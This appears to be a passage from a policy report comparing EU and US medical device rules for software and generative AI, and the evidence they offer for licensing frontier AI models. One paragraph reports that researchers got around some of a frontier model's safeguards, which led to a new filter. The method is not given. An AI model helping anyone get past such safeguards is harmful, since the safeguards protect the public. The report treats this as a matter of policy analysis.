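None of these surveys gives separate numbers of applications, refusals or certificates for software, although Rule 11 was one of the MDR's largest changes to device classification. We therefore do not know whether software waits longer for certification than other devices. The notified bodies record which technologies each certificate covers, so they could supply the figures.

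### What certification costs a small firm

Manufacturers' estimates of the cost of certification vary so widely that the firms must have understood the question differently. In the European Commission's evaluation, a first certificate for a quality system cost an average of about €642,000 among 25 firms, while the notified bodies' fees averaged €43,000. The larger figure seems to include staff time, documentation and clinical data. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's later survey, the median total cost was €50,000 for a quality system certificate and €100,000 for a product certificate. The median cost of maintaining either certificate was €30,000 a year.

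Even at the lower figures, the cost and delay of certification can determine whether a small product launches. Suppose the mole app costs €400,000 to build and its sales would be worth €700,000 if they began at once. These two numbers are invented, but the rest come from the surveys. With self-certification, the company launches the app. With an 18-month wait, €150,000 for certificates and a discount rate of 25 percent, the sales are worth €481,000 today against costs of €550,000, so the company does not launch. At 10 percent, the sales are worth €602,000 and the launch is just worthwhile, but one year's upkeep of both certificates would use up the margin.

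Ignoring upkeep, the app would be worth launching at the higher rate if certification raised the value of its sales to about €800,000. Whether it does may depend on who buys the app. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* (Svempe, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Of the 35 software makers in the survey, 8 agreed that certification was worthwhile when selling to individual consumers. Between 21 and 24 agreed when the buyer was a doctor, an institution, a government or an insurer.

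This is about the clearest support in the European data for Carpenter and colleagues' theory that review creates demand, but it also shows the theory's limits. Professional buyers value an outside check, perhaps because they have to justify their purchases, while consumers may not know what the CE mark on an app means. Under the same rule, a company selling to hospitals may gain from certification, while a company selling through an app store only bears the cost and so has more reason to call its product a wellness app.

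### What software makers say they gave up

In April 2025, Svempe emailed 691 manufacturers with a software product in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. Of the 654 that received the email, 35 replied, or about 5 percent. Six of the 26 companies that had planned a launch had canceled one because of the MDR, and 8 of the 23 that had ever had more than one product had dropped at least one. Costs were the most common complaint, with 31 companies reporting a significant or severe effect.

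Two of her other figures sound worse than the answers they are based on. She writes that 6 companies are leaving the EU market, but the question was whether they had withdrawn, or were withdrawing, *at least one product* from it that they still sold elsewhere. The 10 that might close answered yes to "planning, or at least considering" it, which a frustrated founder could easily do.

The response rate is too low to extend these results to the industry. If none of the companies that ignored the email was thinking of closing, the share considering closure would be 1.5 percent instead of 29 percent. Companies with a grievance have more reason to answer, so the survey probably overstates the harm among registered manufacturers. It also misses companies that had already closed or never tried to enter the market, which understates the harm, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

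Of the 31 surveyed companies that had also operated under the old rules, 15 had to move a product out of Class I and 16 did not. Svempe found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in reported costs, delays or problems with clinical evidence (p-values from 0.30 to 0.42). If Rule 11 itself were the main burden, the first group should have reported more trouble.

I would not conclude from this that Rule 11 was harmless, because the comparison had only about 15 companies on each side, enough to detect only a large difference, and the companies were rating their own difficulties on a five-point scale. But it suggests that much of the burden comes from the MDR's general requirements, which also apply to software that already needed a notified body. If so, changing Rule 11 alone would help many of the companies asking for it less than they expect.

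### The larger surveys

The consultancy EY studied the MDR and its sister regulation, the IVDR, for the European Commission and received 470 replies to an online survey. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) quotes the study as finding that 57 percent of respondents had reduced their portfolios and 24 percent had ceased making devices for the EU market. The article's opening says instead that 17 percent had stopped producing devices entirely, and does not explain the difference. The 24 percent figure is safer to use because it is quoted directly from the study.

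Both percentages must describe fewer than 470 companies, because the 470 respondents included hospitals, patient groups and public authorities, which have no portfolios to cut.

The breakdown by size is even odder. RAPS reports that 69 percent of large companies had cut their portfolios, compared with 13 percent of small and medium-sized ones. If both groups answered the same question, the overall figure could be 57 percent only if almost four-fifths of the companies were large. Yet small and medium-sized firms make up about 90 percent of notified bodies' MDR clients, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. Weighting EY's two groups by that share would lower the overall figure to about 19 percent. The breakdown, if accurate, would also undercut the common claim that small firms suffered most, although a company with more products is more likely to drop at least one.

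The Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of manufacturers gives a figure between these two. Of 152 device makers, 73 (48 percent) had stopped supplying some device to the EU since 2021. Asked for their main reasons, 46 of the 73 said that revenue did not justify the cost of getting the device approved again, and 37 cited low sales. Others had replaced the device or said it had reached the end of its life, and would have withdrawn it anyway. The survey went out through trade associations, social media and other channels, so its response rate is unknown.

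Software may be overrepresented among discontinued products. The device category that includes software made up 23 of the 77 discontinued product types that manufacturers named (about 30 percent), but only about 18 percent of the medical device types in respondents' portfolios. The category also covers hospital equipment and its accessories, so software could account for anywhere from a few of the 23 to most of them.

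Trade associations have also run surveys. According to the European Commission, a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the European industry association, found that over half of manufacturers planned to reduce their portfolios. In its 2024 survey, 52 percent intended to bring their devices for rare conditions under the MDR, and 29 percent planned to bring none. The German association BVMed also surveys its members. These associations know their industry well, but they were campaigning for changes to the MDR, and members who answer know the results will be used in that campaign.

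All these surveys ask companies what they would have done without the MDR, and none includes a group that the MDR did not affect. The European Commission likewise said that it could not estimate from its own evidence how the market would have developed without the new rules, because consistent earlier data did not exist and the pandemic disrupted the same years.

The few figures that do not depend on companies' opinions are less alarming. European patents granted for medical technology rose by 29.5 percent between 2017 and 2024, and the market grew by about 6 percent a year over the past decade. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if this could seriously harm patients. Authorities had received about 40 warnings by the time of the evaluation, and only about a third concerned devices with no alternative.

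These figures don't rule out a loss of innovation. Companies file patents years before a product reaches the market, and they often file in Europe for products they will launch elsewhere. The warnings cover only existing products, not apps that were never launched. But the figures make it hard to believe that the MDR has removed a quarter of the industry, as a quick reading of EY's survey would suggest.

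### Did launches move to the United States?

Launch order is better evidence of diversion than opinions are. Before the MDR, AI devices tended to reach Europe first. *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA and Europe (2015–20)* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) identified 222 such devices with American authorization and 240 with a CE mark. Of the 124 available in both places, 80 (65 percent) had reached Europe first. Muehlematter and his colleagues thought Europe's less rigorous evaluation might be one reason, which fits the preference for Europe that Makower's respondents reported in 2010.

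According to industry surveys, this has changed. In MedTech Europe's 2022 survey, about half of the companies said they had stopped treating the EU as their first choice for getting new devices approved, or soon would. The European Commission also concluded that first launches are increasingly moving elsewhere, particularly to the United States, where companies find the process more predictable, faster and cheaper for small firms. It based this on consultations, position papers and the EY study, so its conclusion largely reflects what companies said.

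Nobody appears to have repeated Muehlematter and colleagues' count for AI devices launched after May 2021, which would be the natural test. The original study could compare launch dates only for devices sold in both markets, so a repeat using the same method would miss products that companies diverted permanently to the United States. The American market also became more attractive for reasons unrelated to European regulation. Doctors there gained billing codes for several AI services after 2018, and investment in AI grew quickly. Either change could also have reduced the share of devices launched first in Europe.

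It would be more convincing to compare software whose class Rule 11 raised with software that already needed a notified body under the directive. If the first group moved to the United States much more than the second, American billing codes or a general boom in AI would not easily explain the difference. This comparison has been difficult because Europe had no public list of devices with their launch dates. Registration in EUDAMED became mandatory for new devices in May 2026, which will help with future launches but will not reliably date earlier ones.

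A later launch in Europe also has some benefit for patients. Svempe's review cites a 2016 study by Hwang and colleagues, which found that devices approved first in the EU later had more safety problems and recalls. The study covered devices sold under the old rules, and European patients who waited for evidence from American use may have avoided some of these problems. If the order has now reversed, American patients try new products first, and Europeans learn from the results.

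### The reform proposal

On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the MDR. The most important changes for software would revise Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class, and replace the fixed five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies. The current rules remain in force, since the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still agree on a text before the changes can become law.

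The benefit would depend on the product. The hypothetical mole app would probably stay above Class I, because melanoma can kill. An app that helps people manage a mild condition has a better chance of returning to self-certification, and its maker would avoid both the wait and the fees. Every certified company would benefit from the end of fixed renewals, including those that Rule 11 never affected. Given Svempe's comparison, this change and other cuts to the general requirements may matter more to software makers than the new classification.

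The reform could also produce the evidence that the MDR's introduction did not. If some software types move back to Class I and similar ones stay where they are, researchers could compare the number of new products and firms in each group before and after the change, as Rogers did for American hardware. EUDAMED covers devices in every class, so products that no longer need a notified body would still appear in the data. The comparison would work best if the EU started collecting the figures now, well before the rules change.

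### How the AI Act applies to devices

Software that uses AI also has to comply with the AI Act. The Act counts AI devices as high-risk if they need a notified body's certificate, so when Rule 11 moved the mole app out of Class I, the app also became subject to requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. If the reform moved the app back to Class I, it would normally no longer have to meet these requirements or those of the higher device class.

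Much of this overlaps with device law, which already requires risk management and technical documentation. The European Commission acknowledged that manufacturers did not know how long a combined assessment would take, partly because notified bodies need a further designation to carry it out. A start-up's certifier could therefore be qualified to assess its app as a medical device but not yet as an AI system.

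The 2026 amendment to the AI Act addressed part of the problem by postponing the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Act still applies to these products, however, and the Commission is left to remove duplicate requirements one at a time. Until it has done so, a company cannot know which duties will remain.

The December 2025 proposal would go further by moving the device regulations to another section of the AI Act's annex, for laws to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The EU would then introduce AI requirements through device law. Manufacturers would have one rulebook instead of two, but patients would have to wait for the new requirements, which could turn out weaker than the Act's.

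### The certifiers' objection

Certifiers object that less checking would make devices less safe, and their data give this some support. Most notified bodies say that at least half of the files they receive are incomplete, and some manufacturers get their product's class wrong. Under self-certification, nobody would catch either mistake before the product went on sale. The FDA had to put every detection software submission of one type on hold, which also supports the certifiers' objection.

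Notified bodies also have a financial interest. The European Commission reports that their fees have risen considerably since the MDR and that certification under it has become a core source of their income. Fewer certificates and longer gaps between reviews would reduce that income, and many notified bodies are already cutting staff. A product with an incomplete file may also still be safe. To support their case, notified bodies would need to publish how often their reviews led a manufacturer to fix a fault that could have hurt someone, and how often they only improved the paperwork.

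Safety data do not yet show whether the MDR has made devices safer. Reports of serious incidents with medical devices rose by more than 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, but the European Commission could not tell whether devices had become less safe or manufacturers had become better at reporting. Most devices on sale had still reached the market under the old rules, so the figures are weak evidence of what the MDR's checks achieve. The EU has had no scandal on the scale of the breast implant fraud since 2021, but five years is a short time to judge by, and that fraud went on for years before anyone noticed.

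The American evidence is somewhat reassuring about removing review from established, moderate-risk products, since Rogers found no rise in serious injuries when the FDA did so. A simple app that calculates a dose from a published formula resembles those products, but an AI model that judges moles does not, because its mistakes are hard to see. The safest version of the reform would probably use the software's class to separate the two, but the classes in Rule 11 depend on how serious the disease is, and only indirectly on how well anyone understands the technology.

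## Generative AI in medicine: general-purpose models meet device rules

Generative AI is software that produces new text, speech or images instead of a score or a yes-or-no answer. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same LLM can explain a blood test, draft a letter to an insurer and plan a holiday. Device rules are written for products with one job that the maker names in advance. LLMs have no single job, which makes them the closest medical parallel to frontier models.

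### Why the usual tests fit badly

The 510(k) route requires a new device to have the same intended use as its predicate, and a general-purpose model has no particular use. A company can get around this by building a product with one narrow purpose on top of the model and asking the FDA to clear that product. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices," in a line quoted by Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It would evaluate the finished device and not the underlying foundation model, a large model that companies adapt to many different tasks.

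That settles what the FDA reviews, but testing the product is still hard. IMVARIA could test its lung software on 300 patients with known diagnoses because each scan produced one answer that was either right or wrong. A patient can type anything into a chatbot over many turns, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. The FDA concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input," as Digital Health Insights reports.

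Suppose that two chatbots each get about 950 of 1,000 questions right on a single run through a test. The first always misses the same 50 questions, which all concern drug doses for people with kidney disease, and always gets the rest right. The second has a 5 percent chance of error on any question, every time someone asks it. The first is dangerous to one group of patients, and its maker could block that topic. The second can give any patient a wrong answer, and someone who asks it five questions has a 23 percent chance of getting at least one.

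Public test questions may also be in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. The device maker often rents its model from another company, which can update it at any time. However, the change control plans that the FDA now authorizes are based on the assumption that the maker decides when its product changes.

### What the FDA has authorized

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, none of them generative. This seems to conflict with UpDoc's announcement in June 2026 that it had received clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing LLMs, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar to UpDoc's app by voice or text, and the app gives them insulin instructions.

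FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a cloud program that calculates insulin doses after a doctor sets the type of insulin, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it. The document mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and it marks clinical studies as "not applicable." The predicate was an earlier insulin dosing product, and the device's legal category was written for calculators of lung function. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that review took 85 days, well under the usual time for an AI-enabled 510(k).

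In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics could not determine whether UpDoc's announcement referred to this clearance or a later one. If it referred to this one, both statements could still be true, provided the FDA calls a device generative only when the function it reviewed is generative. UpDoc's device may use a generative model for the conversation and ordinary code to choose the dose.

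This design reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the model recorded a blood sugar reading of 105 as 205, the calculator would correctly compute a dose for the wrong reading. UpDoc's change control plan requires that the same inputs always give the same dose, but none of its six categories of change covers replacing a language model.

Some cleared imaging products are built on foundation models. Aidoc's newer software for flagging urgent scans uses a model it calls CARE, and IntuitionLabs counts a 2026 clearance of this kind among the landmark authorizations. The underlying model is broad, but the product only flags a scan for a specific finding, so reviewers can still test it on labeled scans. Outsiders cannot reliably count such devices because the FDA's list does not tag them, though the agency said it would explore ways to do so, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July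 FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

The FDA has granted breakthrough status to a handful of generative products, including Cognita's model for reading chest X-rays and drafting the report. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, reports that the model made X-ray reading 18 percent more efficient in preliminary data. Breakthrough status does not allow a company to sell its product, but the agency's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

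### The FDA's two axes

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes.

The paper sorts each function of a product along two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: giving information without steering the user, directing the user toward an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could do if someone relied on it. Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples:

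| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain; how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Wording alone does not determine a product's regulatory position. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "recommend." Adding "talk to your doctor" does not change that. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may also carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist.

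This is stricter than the FDA's approach to wellness products and decision support, where the maker's own description strongly affects whether review applies. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not address which generative products are devices, match positions on the grid to Classes I to III, or specify how much evidence each position requires.

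### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA proposes what it calls a competency-based approach to testing before sale, modeled loosely on how doctors qualify. Medical schools sample students' knowledge and watch them at work before letting them practice, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet.

The equivalent for software begins with benchmarking, which means running many automated tests on the version the maker will sell. The paper lists ten elements to test, including recognizing an emergency, staying within the product's purpose when a user pushes it elsewhere, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and answering consistently when someone rephrases a question. Reviewers would count excessive caution as a fault, since a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency room also does harm.

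The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor:

1. running the product on past patients' real questions or records
2. running it silently alongside normal care, so that nobody acts on its answers
3. testing it on actors trained to play patients
4. having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
5. a prospective study, which in some cases would be a randomized trial

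Riskier products would need the later methods. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

Passing a broad exam is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a doctor. An exam samples a small part of what a doctor knows, and we trust the rest because human skills tend to come together. Someone who can manage a complicated heart patient, for example, can almost certainly read a drug label. We have much less reason to assume this about a language model, which may handle the hard case and fail the easy one. Silent tests on real patients should therefore carry more weight.

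States, not the FDA, license doctors, and some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### Less evidence before launch, more after

The question with the largest financial stakes is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if the maker monitors the product closely after launch. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

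Innolitics argues that this would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. It sells regulatory services to these companies and has lobbied for the idea since 2024, but the financial argument is sound. A $5 million trial before launch left the invented scan reader $5.2 million short. Spending the $5 million on monitoring at launch instead, and only if the FDA authorized the product, would cut the shortfall to $1.9 million. The start-up would still drop the product unless monitoring cost less than about $2.1 million.

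The first patients to use a product take on risks that a trial would have revealed, and the FDA has less leverage once the product is on sale. Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with the idea. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps, and in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

Monitoring also requires knowing when the underlying model has changed. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information, such as where the training data came from and how they will announce updates. Device makers could cite these filings in their own submissions. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a drug application that relies on a capsule maker's secret recipe. But capsule makers get their income from drug companies, while medical devices are a small market for developers of general-purpose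 models. The FDA asks what would make developers take part, given their "limited incentive to disclose."

### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible when a product fails. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be accountable for safety and performance, because they think developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, according to MedTech Dive, medical groups also wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while patients asked for stronger reporting after launch and device companies asked the agency to use its existing rules.

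The hospitals' position is reasonable for faults in the model, which a small clinic has no means of finding. It is weaker for faults that come from local use, as when a hospital's patients differ from those in the developer's tests. Only the hospital sees how the model performs on its own patients, so the developer can monitor this only if the hospital shares its data.

Device makers have mostly defended the current system. Their trade association, AdvaMed, argued after the FDA's first meeting on generative AI that the agency's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

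The most detailed objection is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the two axes as a way to decide how much evidence a product needs but opposes using them as an unofficial new classification system. If a small change in description moved a product into a much stricter category, companies would design around the boundary instead of the risk. Europe's Rule 11 and the FDA's wellness policy suggest that this worry is justified. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency," which is as much a safety argument as a commercial one because a general finding could imply abilities that nobody has tested.

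Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for health.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues in JAMA Health Forum that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use (summarized in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). He would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

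The proposal has some logic, since a hospital that builds a model for its own wards isn't selling it and can check the results against its own patients' records, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. But large academic centers already have the most staff and data, and the proposal would do little for a rural hospital that has to buy its software. It would also need a clear rule for when one center shares its model with another, since the model then starts to look like an unreviewed product.

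### The chatbots people already use

People ask general chatbots for medical advice on a scale that no authorized device approaches. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each day. By comparison, almost 17,000 American patients a month received an AI service with its own billing code in late 2025. According to MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of LLM users in a JMIR Mental Health study reported using one for mental health. The FDA does not currently oversee these chatbots, mainly because their makers do not sell them for a medical purpose.

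Good evidence on whether general-purpose models help is scarce and mixed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what the problem might be and where to seek care. The three LLMs tested named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on their own. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group who used whatever source they normally would. Participants left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the answer.

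The models in that study date from 2024, and current ones are much better. Still, the main failure was in the conversation, which a better score on medical knowledge does not automatically fix. A fixed set of exam questions would have missed this failure completely, though the FDA's actors playing patients might catch it.

Trained users may get more out of these models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where an LLM checked some clinicians' decisions in the background. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but the study found no significant difference in patient outcomes. OpenAI, which made the model, was a partner in the study.

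Evidence of harm consists mostly of individual cases. In one 2025 case report, doctors treated a man for bromide poisoning after he consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. Such cases show that harm happens, but its rate is unknown because nobody counts either the bad answers or the people whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor in time. Developers of general chatbots, like makers of AI scribes, have no duty under device law to report injuries, so the most widely used medical AI also has the least safety data.

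### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a different way of letting AI into medicine. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

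Oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. On the FDA's grid, the software's independence would increase at each stage, but the consequences of a mistake would stay limited because the list of drugs is short.

The pilot's stages can catch common errors early but would probably miss rare ones. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the physician notices every mistake. If the AI makes a serious mistake once in 100 prescriptions, the physician has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients and a 99 percent chance by the 500th. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chances are 10 and 39 percent. Missing rare errors is acceptable for acne creams but would not be for stroke treatment.

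This arrangement gets the product to patients sooner than premarket review would, and it produces evidence from real use. The checks relax in stages, depending on the number of patients treated. A stronger version would also require the AI's error rate to stay below a set limit before the checks relax, much as a change control plan sets pass marks in advance.

### Held back, or out of reach?

Device rules do not apply to most medical use of generative AI, so they are not holding it back. General chatbots and note-taking tools have spread without review. Some LLM tools for radiologists may also avoid review under the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support, according to Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

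The rules do reach a company that wants to say openly that its product diagnoses or treats, and they seem to be having an effect there. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works with device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency clarifies what it wants. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. This is one lawyer's impression, but it fits Stern's work on unsettled requirements.

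The absence of authorized generative devices is not strong evidence that regulation is blocking them. The technology is new, a De Novo review takes about a year, and some companies may have no convincing results to submit. The chief executive of Aidoc, which already has many clearances, described guidance on generative AI as helpful but not critical. Uncertainty about the rules probably matters more to small firms without that experience, and it may last. The FDA took more than five years to go from its first discussion paper on modifications to AI software to final guidance, although *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

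Review is probably delaying a fairly small group of openly medical products, and unclear requirements probably cause more of the delay than strict ones. The larger problem is uneven treatment. A start-up that builds a careful chatbot for one disease, tests it and makes a medical claim must pay for review and wait, while a free general chatbot already answers the same questions. Stricter rules for the start-up would push more patients toward the untested general chatbot.

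Published counts of requests for advice and later filings would also help. If filings jump soon after the agency settles its requirements, uncertainty about those requirements was the main obstacle. If filings stay low, the likelier causes are the cost of the evidence, the lack of payment, or products that do not yet work well enough.

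## What the evidence implies for licensing frontier models

Unlike device rules, a license for frontier models would apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for, and under some proposals a developer would need one before training began. The relevance of the medical evidence to these proposals depends on who would need permission, from whom, and for what.

### Who would need permission, and from whom

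In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", which could revoke the licenses of developers that failed to meet safety standards. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reprints his testimony beside a 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They suggested a government license for deploying a frontier model widely, and possibly for developing one.

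Later proposals came from very different political camps. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported on a May 2026 letter in which Steve Bannon and 60 others urged President Trump to have the government vet such systems before release. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office describes a plan to pause advanced AI development until a new agency has rules and a review process. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator to license frontier developers under a three-tier system.

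Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's models possible, called in October 2026 for FDA-style approval, in which a company must satisfy the regulator before it can release a product. In December, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*.

Other drafts in Congress would require less. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a House draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety reports before each release and submit to audits by private verifiers. The verifiers would need a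 license from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The table compares six of these proposals.

| Proposal | Who needs permission | For what | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Developers above a set level of capability | Work on such models | A new agency |
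| Energy Department testing bill, 2025 | Developers of covered models | Any deployment, including open-source release | No permit, but they must comply with the department's testing |
| Sanders bill | Developers of advanced AI | Development and deployment, after a pause | A new cabinet-level agency |
| AI Threat Prevention Act, 2026 | Developers, who must first have a system tested | Use or deployment; a ban on the most dangerous systems | Independent testers |
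| Senate draft, 2026 | Nobody | | The government could block an unsafe model |
| Anthropic draft, 2026 | Nobody | | The government would have to convince a court |

The Energy Department bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update. The Future of Life Institute does not say in its summary who would decide whether a system had passed its tests.

The proposals differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. A slow regulator delays the product if approval is required, but leaves the public exposed under Anthropic's draft, because the model goes on sale anyway. American drug law had a weaker version of Anthropic's default until 1962, when Congress removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decisions. The same law raised the standard of proof, so Peltzman's figures cannot show how much the default mattered.

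Anthropic's draft bill would also let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Officials could rarely prove such a risk before a release, because a new model's dangers are usually uncertain until people use it. Critics told the outlet that the bill would let technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the company would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

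### The American reviews of summer 2026

The United States tried something close to licensing in June and July 2026, although the government denies that it was licensing. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

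The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to forbid access by any foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department let certain American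 organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable became available again on July 1, after 19 days offline.

The government gave several reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the model, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day of the order, cites an official who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

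Anthropic disputed the basis for the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic tested the findings and said weaker models, including its own and competitors', could identify the same software flaws.

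The company still built a new filter, which stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its directive, so most of the technical argument on record comes from Anthropic.

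Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI began a preview with 20 partners on June 26, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, after CAISI tested it.

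A source described this to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a July report, as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the June order as barring mandatory licensing. The order's text only bars reading the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory license, and Commerce had used a different power against Anthropic.

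### How much the delays cost

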